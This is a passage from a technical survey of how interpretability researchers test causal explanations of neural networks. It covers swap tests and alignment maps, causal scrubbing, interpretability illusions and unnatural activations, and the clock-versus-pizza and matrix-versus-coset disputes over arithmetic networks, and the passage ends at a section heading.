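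These maps can be hard to train. For one small model, the training error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. The researchers also repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model with different random seeds. One trained version could do the task, but they found no good alignment for it. They suspect they hadn't tuned the search well enough. A low score with a non-linear map is therefore weak evidence against a candidate, just as it is with a rotation.

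In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different names for training and testing the map. In the untrained model, the alignment failed completely. The map had apparently learned which activations make the model output particular names, which didn't help with new names. In the fully trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA, and the linear map did reasonably well.

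New names are thus a useful check, because they separated a model that can do the task from one that can't. But Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm with new names, so we don't know whether they would also separate two algorithms that both solve the task. They might not, because the test examples in the hierarchical equality task were also new, being random lists of numbers, and the non-linear map still scored over 80% on an untrained network. That task has only two possible answers, which probably makes it easier for a map to produce the right one without help from the network.

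### The earlier debate about probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes, small classifiers used to decode a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can compute the variable itself, as a decoder could compute o1 AND o2, so its accuracy may reflect the probe's ability rather than the network's.

Interventions seemed to solve the problem with probes, because a swap has to change what the network does. Sutter and colleagues argue that the problem remains, because the choice of alignment map raises the same question as the choice of probe. In their proof, the map computes the algorithm's answer and selects activations that produce it, so the network's response to the swap is no longer evidence that the network computes the variable.

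Sutter and colleagues list several partial remedies from the debate about probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and discounting its accuracy accordingly. Others plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, or measured how compactly one could describe the variable with the probe's help. All of these have natural counterparts for alignment maps, and researchers have already tried the first. But none of them settles how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map. If A passes with a simple map at 90% and B passes with a complicated one at 99%, a plot shows the trade-off but gives no rule for preferring A or B.

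The dilemma in the paper's title is that we may miss variables the network stores in another way if we allow only linear maps, but once we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled limit on how complex those maps can be.

### How far to trust the linear restriction

The best reasons for using linear maps come from the same experiments, where these maps picked out the right algorithm in the networks trained to follow one and tracked the Pythia model's growing ability. Sutter and colleagues say the Pythia result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't give a formal justification. They also note that the linear maps' IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can add something that isn't in the model.

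There is no general reason to expect every variable to be linear, since the layers that compute and read them are non-linear. Sutter and colleagues list several apparent counterexamples to linearity. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they arrange numbers on a helix. White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a non-linear probe than with a linear one of the same size. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks store sequences in a fundamentally non-linear way.

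The recurrent networks are a more serious counterexample to DAS than the circle of days. A circle lies in a flat plane, so DAS can use a rotation to give that plane two coordinates and then swap both at once. This would replace one day with another even though no single direction corresponds to the day. Olah and Jermyn made a related point in 2024, that linear representation depends on whether features add and scale in the right way, not on whether each has only one dimension. The circle is therefore a problem for a search that allows each variable only one coordinate, but not necessarily for linear maps in general. In the recurrent networks, the non-linearity doesn't come only from using too few dimensions.

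A restriction to linear maps may also be too loose. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues studied a made-up rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. A model that knows English shouldn't follow this rule. Yet in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, swaps made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations had a moderate effect, and the slightly more flexible map from the carry experiment had a much stronger one. Sutter and colleagues also proved that linear maps can create such false connections under fairly general conditions, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions. These connections can involve activations that the model wouldn't normally produce from those inputs.

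A high score for the gender rule is harmless because nobody would propose that rule as an explanation. But a high score for a plausible candidate, such as the carry in addition, would look like a discovery, so the researcher needs a way to tell whether the alignment map found the variable or created it.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards against maps complex enough to count as "gerrymandered": giving each high-level variable its own separate group of low-level variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. The map in the proof also gives each variable a separate coordinate, so the first safeguard would exclude it only if the groups had to consist of the network's original neurons, which would also rule out DAS. The third doesn't defeat the theorem, which already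 covers joint changes, but it may well expose a map learned from limited data.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes a network, an algorithm and a correct alignment as given, and examines which further changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve the relation. An answer would help researchers recognise when two alignments differ only in notation, but it wouldn't show whether the alignment they started from was correct.

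Knowledge of the task can also limit which alignment maps are allowed. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that theories of sound structure and word formation can supply explicit, falsifiable constraints on these maps. For instance, if two sounds differ in only one feature according to a theory, one could require the map to reflect that. This approach is more promising for language than for a logic puzzle, where there is no theory of how a network ought to store o1 AND o2. It also works only if the researcher fixes the constraints before seeing any scores, because otherwise they could easily loosen them until the favoured algorithm passes.

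## Inputs and internal states that the test does not cover

Even with simple alignment maps, the swap test can make a false algorithm look correct if the test set lacks the inputs that would expose it. A swap can also put the network into an internal state that no input produces, and the network's behavior in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

### Too few inputs

The earlier network with two hidden units, q = o1 OR o3 and r = o2 OR o3, computes B, and swapping both units together matched A's predictions for p on only 40 of the 64 pairs. But if o3 is 0 in every puzzle the researcher collected, then q equals o1 and r equals o2, so swapping both units makes the network return o1 AND o2 from the source, as A predicts.

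| Inputs in the test | Swaps | Matches with A |
|---|---|---|
| o3 = 0 in every base and source | 16 | 16 |
| o3 = 0 in every base, any source | 32 | 20 |
| any base, o3 = 0 in every source | 32 | 20 |
| any base, any source | 64 | 40 |

B also passes all 16 swaps in the first row, so those swaps give no reason to prefer either algorithm. But choosing A could mislead an engineer who wants the output to follow o3 alone. According to A, holding p at 0 would achieve this. In this network, however, giving the two units any values they took in the test when p was 0 makes the output 0 on every input, including those where o3 is 1.

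When o3 is always 0 in this example, p is the final answer, so A becomes the trivial model that Pîslar and colleagues described. This is a warning sign, and a researcher can check for it by seeing whether the candidate's variables ever take different values within the test set. The check is less reliable for a language model, because a fact that stays constant across the test set may not appear in any candidate.

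### A puzzle about which input is the cause

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to a network with two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 does not affect the output. Only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur.

The candidate algorithm is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines the output. The post correctly matches Y2 with X3 but matches Y1 with X2. The candidate still passes because X2 always has the same value as X1, so the ordinary runs agree, and forcing Y2 and X3 to the same value gives the same output. A valid causal abstraction therefore seems to identify the wrong input as the cause. On the input (1, 0), it would predict an output of 0, while the network returns 1.

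The post's author directs this complaint at definitions like the one Geiger and colleagues gave in 2025. One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. Given any valid abstraction, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on all the original inputs but breaks the abstraction on one new input. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle was that an abstraction can misdescribe the mechanism even on inputs where its predictions are right. Another suggestion was to add the condition X1 = X2 to the explanation. The author answered that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

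The puzzle is more a problem for how people interpret the definition's results than for the definition itself. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), "the value of X1" and "the value of X2" are always equal, so the network matches the candidate equally well whichever name the researcher uses. The match therefore doesn't show which input is the cause. Setting X2 to 1 while keeping X1 at 0 would settle this, because the output would stay at 0. The post's definition doesn't require this experiment because it covers only interventions on intermediate variables. In practice, the experiment is often as easy as writing a new prompt, but the researcher must first notice that two features always occur together.

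### Why different tests accept different hypotheses

Other tests also replace activations, but they choose the replacements differently from the swap test. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain neuron records whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The method may then replace the neuron's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. For any part of the network that is unimportant under the hypothesis, it uses activations from a random input. Working backwards from the output, it makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, then checks whether the network still performs as well on average.

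A vague hypothesis is hard to refute with causal scrubbing because it allows few replacements. In the two-unit network, for example, someone might claim that each unit stores a complete record of the input, and that the output is 1 if the correct answer for both records is 1. This is false, since each unit holds a single true-or-false value. But causal scrubbing may only replace a unit's activation with one from an input that has the same complete record. Only the same input does, so the replacement changes nothing and the hypothesis passes.

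An ordinary swap refutes the hypothesis. With (0, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0) as the source, both correct answers are 0, so the hypothesis predicts 0 after a swap at q. After the swap, the network has q = 1 from the source and r = 1 from the base, and it returns 1.

A third method, locally consistent abstraction, checks each step of the algorithm separately. It translates the activations into values of the algorithm's variables and checks whether each value follows from the ones just before it. This also refutes the complete-record hypothesis, because one true-or-false value isn't enough to recover three facts. But it can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual combinations. In the earlier network with a third unit, t, the output equals q AND r on every ordinary input, so B passes a local check that uses ordinary runs. B failed the joint-swap test on 20 of 512 combinations. Causal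 scrubbing also refutes B. Because B doesn't include t, the program fills t from a random input, and the network then gives a wrong answer 5 times in 64 on average.

The swap test can accept a variable that the model doesn't compute, because IIA compares only final outputs. A researcher could add a useless variable to B, such as whether an odd number of the facts are true, and assign it to a neuron that has no effect on the output. Under B, swapping this variable should not change the output, and swapping the neuron's value doesn't, so the addition passes the test. A local check would reject it if the neuron doesn't hold the variable's value.

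Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate all incorrect hypotheses. It tests whether an activation groups the inputs in the same way as the matching variable, which is weaker than testing what the variable computes. A follow-up post, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, claims that the method can't differentiate hypotheses that give the same outputs. A commenter objected that this depends on how finely the hypothesis divides the computation. If it splits the sorting algorithm quicksort into several steps, scrubbing should fail on a model that uses mergesort instead. Similarly, A and B in the logic puzzle are indistinguishable as single steps from input to answer, and a test can separate them only if the researcher specifies which sites in the model hold p, or q and r.

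### A direction that does more than the whole

DAS swaps only some directions within a layer, and this can have an effect that swapping all the activations there would not. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

- h1 equals x, but the output ignores it;
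- h2 is always 0, though it would affect the output with a weight of 2;
- h3 equals x, and the output adds it with a weight of 1.

The output is therefore 2 × h2 + h3 = x. Makelov and colleagues call h1 disconnected and h2 dormant. Neither helps copy x, but a swap that combines them can make them appear to.

For these two neurons alone, the base input x = 1 gives (h1, h2) = (1, 0), and the source input x = 5 gives (5, 0). Swapping along the diagonal direction takes the sum h1 + h2 from the source, which is 5, and keeps the difference h1 − h2 from the base, which is 1, so h1 must be 3 and h2 must be 2.

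| | h1 | h2 | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, after swapping both neurons | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, after swapping along the diagonal | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The third neuron still adds 1, so the output after the diagonal swap is 5, as if the swap had replaced x. The output matches a replacement of x for every pair of inputs. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the diagonal direction holds x, although the swap works by giving h2 a value it never normally has.

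Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between Mary and John. They used DAS to find a single direction that carries the order of the names. One search covered the 3,072 neurons of an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Another search covered the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference has disappeared, and how often the answer flipped.

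| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus the part the next computations ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

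The MLP maps its 3,072 activations to only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, which suggests that it had worked like the diagonal in the toy network. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation. They expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common wherever one component passes information to another and an MLP lies between them.

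They also connect the illusion to fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer to a factual question. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This may explain why earlier researchers found little connection between where a fact seemed to be stored and where editing it worked.

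### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h3 carries x. But h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation a swap using this remainder has only 20% of the original effect. With the inputs above, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

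This calculation depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the direction look even more illusory, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. Rescaling still doesn't make the test useful in this example, because the toy network has one output and so reads its hidden layer along only one direction, (0, 2, 1). Removing the ignored part of the diagonal direction and rescaling leaves that same direction, so the supposed illusion passes too. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so the test can at least give different results for different directions.

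Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, while the model does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. They would treat that as a failure to find the variable, so there is no successful explanation to call an illusion. They add that a reduction in preference can look large without changing anything important. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the preference for that name falls by about 50%, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size could together change the answer.

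Wu and colleagues also criticise the fact-editing experiment for training each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could just produce the source's answer, as in the trivial model, and there is no reason to expect it to work on other facts.

Requiring a high IIA would have excluded the MLP direction, but it isn't a general safeguard, because the diagonal direction in the toy network scores 100%. Wu and colleagues would not call the diagonal direction an illusion either. They describe the network as computing x − x + x, so it contains more than one copy of x, which they regard as a fact about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer puts the diagonal direction in the role of h3. But they argue that a similar rotation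 in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

### When the training objective enlarges the effect

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) explains when swapping part of a network's state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. If one splits the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole state. One part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts push the output the other way. In the toy network, which is linear, the sum is exact. Swapping h1 and h2 together has no effect because swapping along one diagonal adds 4 to the output and swapping along the other subtracts 4.

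DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a more probable answer, even after the swap has had as much effect as replacing the whole input. In a movie review given to the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer about 10% as far as replacing the review did. Swapping only the direction that DAS found moved it 86% as far. Across six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where swapping the whole state had no clear effect, and DAS produced a clear effect at 4,300 of them. When they trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

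They therefore recommend reporting the effect of a whole-state swap next to every learned one. This helps check claims about location, since p is unlikely to be at a site where swapping the whole state has no effect. It can't establish that a direction holds the right variable. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than its whole-state swap (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the toy network, swapping along the diagonal has exactly the same effect as swapping all three neurons, so the comparison doesn't reveal a problem unless the researcher makes it for h1 and h2 alone.

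The excess may also not show up in IIA. If swapping the whole state already gives the predicted answer every time, a direction with three times that effect gets the same perfect score.

### Harmless and harmful unnatural states

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions create unnatural activations and when this matters. Simple geometry suggests that unnatural activations should be common. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every swap. Grant and colleagues also found that interventions on real language models shifted activations away from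 their natural distribution, including in the Boundless DAS experiment with price ranges.

They call a shift harmless if the later layers respond as they would have without it, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. But the same shift can be harmless to one claim and harmful to another. In the toy network, the diagonal swap produces (3, 2, 1), while the natural state for x = 5 is (5, 0, 5). The output weights give 5 for both, so the difference is harmless if the claim is only that the output layer returns 5, but harmful if the claim is that h1 and h2 normally carry x. Even the uncontroversial swap of h3 produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), but this state differs from the natural one only in h1, which does not affect the output.

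Their example of a harmful shift uses a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The network has three hidden units and chooses A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit. To turn a B state into an A state, the researchers add the average A state minus the average B state. This is a common kind of intervention, but it is not a swap. For one of the two B states, the network then answers "A" as intended, but only because the third unit becomes active, which no natural A input causes.

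The altered state can also produce an unnatural output when the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, "C", and a context signal to the network. While the signal is below 0.75, the altered state still produces "A". At 0.9 it produces "C", which no natural state would do at that level. A test that only used signals below 0.75 would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

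One possible remedy is to move an altered state back towards the natural ones. Projecting the altered B state onto the region between the two natural A states deactivates the third unit, and the network no longer answers "A". However, the projected state is the average of the two A states, which no input produces either, so projecting a state this way does not guarantee that the result is natural.

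Grant and colleagues' main remedy changes how DAS learns its alignment map. For each swap, they average natural states in which the variables have the values the swap should produce, such as p = 1 and o3 = 0. They then penalise the map according to how far the swapped state is from this average.

In the price-range experiment, a small penalty made the swapped activations more natural without lowering the IIA. Grant and colleagues also tried the penalty alone, without rewarding correct outputs, in a network that sorted artificial activations into ten classes. They measured unnaturalness with the earth mover's distance, which reflects how far one set of points must move to match another.

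| Training objective for the map | Distance from natural states | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Natural states only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Both maps have almost perfect IIA, although one produces swapped states more than four times as far from the natural ones. When the researchers trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, the maps trained to keep swapped states close to natural ones did better. The distance measured in training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the second group.

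These settings were simple and artificial, and the penalty reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling the two apart, and they caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The candidate algorithm also determines which natural states the penalty averages, so the penalty can't independently confirm that the candidate is right. Keeping states natural isn't enough on its own, either. Algorithm C, which needlessly computes whether an odd number of facts are true, passed every swap using only natural states.

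### When two pathways are each enough

A correct algorithm can also fail the test, because changing one cause has no visible effect if another cause is sufficient. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination, with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

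Suppose a network computes A but stores p twice, and its output is 1 if either copy of p is 1 or o3 is 1. A researcher who finds and swaps only one copy will get the predicted result when p should change from 0 to 1, but when p should change from 1 to 0, the other copy keeps the output at 1. Of the 12 swaps that should change the output, only six do, so the IIA is 58 out of 64, or 91%. With three copies and a majority vote, swapping one copy never changes the output. Its IIA is 52 out of 64, the same as for a neuron that does nothing, even though it holds p. Swapping all the copies together gives 64 out of 64 in both networks.

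Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off. This would reveal a single copy in the first network, but in the second, the researcher has to change at least two copies at once. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so Mueller suggests building up sets of components step by step and using varied inputs on which the components may behave differently.

A related problem, preemption, occurs when one cause stops another from having an effect. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle without hers. Similarly, language models contain "backup" attention heads that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally perform a task. These backups are easier to find than simultaneous causes, because a researcher can disable the known heads and see which others begin to affect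 the output.

When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Multiple causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Chen and colleagues later found a closer example in GPT-2, where accuracy fell sharply only when they removed at least two of three edges. But accuracy measures only whether the right name scores highest, so removing a single edge may have reduced that name's lead without changing the answer. Measuring the lead would help show whether the edges are redundant.

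Intermediate steps may also not show up in the output because changing an early variable in a network can alter a later one without changing the answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

Mueller found a practical case in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis, which kept only components that affected the output, had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not what produced it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the target instead of the final answer, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Including such local effects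 makes the explanation much larger, because many components influence one another without contributing much to the behaviour under study.

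## Disputed explanations of arithmetic networks

In two cases, researchers have analyzed networks that do arithmetic almost perfectly and proposed different algorithms for them. They disagreed even though the networks were small enough for them to read every weight and test every input.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does such sums, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method they described the clock algorithm. It places the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart if there are twelve, and adds their angles. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, so the sum is 390 degrees. This is the same direction as 30 degrees, where 1 is.

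A network holds coordinates rather than angles. Here 10 is (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1). To add the angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other:

```
first coordinate:   0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
second coordinate:  0.50 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.50
```

The result, (0.87, 0.50), is the position of 1. Attention can do this multiplication because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input.

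The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, though not at the same distance from it:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 |
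| 3 and 10 | 15° | 0.26 |

Doubling 195 degrees gives 390, so all three pairs lead to 1. The network can approximately double the angle using only absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| gives roughly the first coordinate of the doubled angle, and a similar difference using x + y and x − y gives the second. For 10 and 3, the result points to about 27 degrees, closer to 1 than to any other number. A network that uses ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can easily compute absolute values because |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

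The pizza algorithm's weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

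Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, attention gave both numbers the same fixed weight, while in others the network learned the weights as usual. The researchers expected the two algorithms to differ in ways they could detect.

If a network only averages the two points, a small change to either point has the same effect on the output. Gradient symmetricity measures how similar these effects are, and is 100% when they are identical. The pizza algorithm should also give the correct answer a higher score when the midpoint is farther from the centre, so the score should depend on the distance between the two numbers. Distance irrelevance measures how much the score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to its overall variation, so a low value suggests the pizza algorithm.

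| Measurement | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

They also deleted all but one circle from each network. With fixed attention, accuracy then fell to zero for pairs at particular distances, as the pizza algorithm predicts. With learned attention, accuracy did not depend on distance. For single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

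This is strong evidence that the fixed-attention network does not use the clock algorithm. The evidence that the other network does use it is weaker, because it is largely the absence of signs of the pizza algorithm. That network's scores also depended on the sum of the two numbers, which the clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the network's last step was imperfect once they had removed the other circles.

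As attention changed gradually from fixed to learned, networks switched fairly sharply from showing traces of one algorithm to showing traces of the other, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may use the clock algorithm on one circle and the pizza algorithm on another. But only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 12% or lower in deeper ones. The clock and the pizza therefore don't cover every algorithm these networks might use.

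The clock and pizza algorithms would have been hard to tell apart with an ordinary swap test. If a researcher replaces the whole combined signal from 3 + 10 with the one from 6 + 7, both algorithms still predict an answer of 1. Their predictions differ only in the score, which should stay the same in a clock and rise from 0.26 to 0.97 in a pizza with one circle. IIA doesn't capture that difference because it measures only answers.

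### One algorithm or two?

The finding attracted attention because it seemed to contradict the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar internal mechanisms. Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers defend universality in different ways.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general algorithm that covers both. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, 10 + 3 modulo 12 can be found using modulo 3 and modulo 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves 1 modulo 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number in both lists.

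Since 59 is prime, it doesn't split this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds to a group of answers close together on its circle, and several circles together single out one answer. They found the same kind of neuron in the first hidden layer of transformers with fixed attention, transformers with learned attention and plain feed-forward networks. The neuron's input is a wave in the first number plus a wave of the same frequency in the second. In the feed-forward networks, they could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. The theory also predicts that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did.

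This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' work. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement with different data structures, and allow that clock and pizza circuits may compute the required features differently. Both kinds of network follow one algorithm when described at that level of detail, but that description doesn't specify whether a particular network multiplies or averages.

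Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the textbook clock does not occur in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape formed by each group's inputs across all pairs of numbers. A clock would produce a circle, with pairs that have the same sum at a single point. A pizza would produce a filled disc, with those pairs spread along a line. If the neurons kept the two numbers separate, the shape would be a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

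They examined one clock network and one pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. Both contained a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. (A circle would also need only two dimensions, so the evidence for a disc is the filled-in shape, not the percentage.) Activations in both networks were strongest when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza network. Of the four architectures compared, only the feed-forward network that received the two numbers side by side contained a torus instead of a disc.

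The paper also proves that only the disc and the torus are possible, given certain conditions on the neurons. One condition is that a neuron's input is a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. A clock needs a wave in their sum, so the proof excludes the clock by assumption. The evidence against the clock is that neurons in the first hidden layer of trained networks fit this assumption. In deeper layers of transformers, however, McCracken and colleagues found neurons that follow the sum directly.

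The disc doesn't explain why the two kinds of network scored so differently on the original measurements. Perhaps the weights after the hidden layer remove most of the dependence on distance when attention is learned, or perhaps the two discs differ in a way that this comparison missed. One useful test would be to swap one disc's activations between pairs with the same sum and measure how the scores change. If the scores changed in the same way in both networks, there would be little reason to distinguish the two kinds. If they changed only in the network with fixed attention, the two would share a representation but use it differently.

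The averaging account is now much more complete. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. Each neuron ends up with one frequency, and its output wave is shifted by exactly twice as much as its input wave, which is how the network doubles the angle. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the errors cancel when the network adds up the neurons' outputs. A neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights, so networks that use different frequencies may be following the same algorithm. Because this network adds the representations of its two inputs before doing anything else, it can't show whether learned attention would lead to a clock.

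### Matrices or cosets

The other dispute concerns groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the six ways of arranging three objects. The notation 231 means that object 2 comes first, object 3 second and object 1 last. Multiplying 231 by 213 means taking the entries of 231 in the order that 213 lists (second, first, third), which gives 321. Multiplying 213 by 231 gives 132, so the order of multiplication matters.

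The arrangements 123 and 213 both leave object 3 in last place. They form a subgroup, because multiplying them by each other or by themselves never gives anything else. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same arrangement gives a coset. Multiplying 132 by each of the two gives 132 and 312, which both end in object 2. Multiplying in the opposite order gives 132 and 231, which both have object 3 in the middle. These cosets therefore sort arrangements either by which object is in a certain place or by where a certain object is. Modular addition is also a group, and the list 1, 4, 7, 10 from the earlier example is one of its cosets.

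*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks multiply group elements using matrices. For example, one can write an arrangement of three objects as a 3-by-3 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if object i is in place j, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrices of two arrangements gives the matrix of their product. To score a possible answer, the algorithm multiplies this matrix by the inverse of the answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal. The total is the number of places in which the answer agrees with the true product, so the correct answer scores 3 and the others score 1 or 0. The proposal itself uses irreducible representations, which are matrix forms that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. For modular addition, these are rotations, and the algorithm becomes the clock algorithm.

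Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and concluded that networks use cosets. For example, subtraction can show whether object 1 is last in the product of 231 and 213. Object 1 is in place 3 of 231, and 213 ends in object 3. The difference is 3 − 3 = 0, so object 1 is last in the product, which is 321. Any other difference would mean that it isn't last. A neuron can do this subtraction by giving each coset a number, and nine such checks identify the product of any two arrangements.

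The nine checks correspond to the nine entries in the product's grid, and the number of successful checks equals the matrix algorithm's score. The two accounts therefore agree on the outputs and on much of the information in the network, but differ on whether the network multiplies matrices or compares numbers assigned to cosets.

### The evidence on each side

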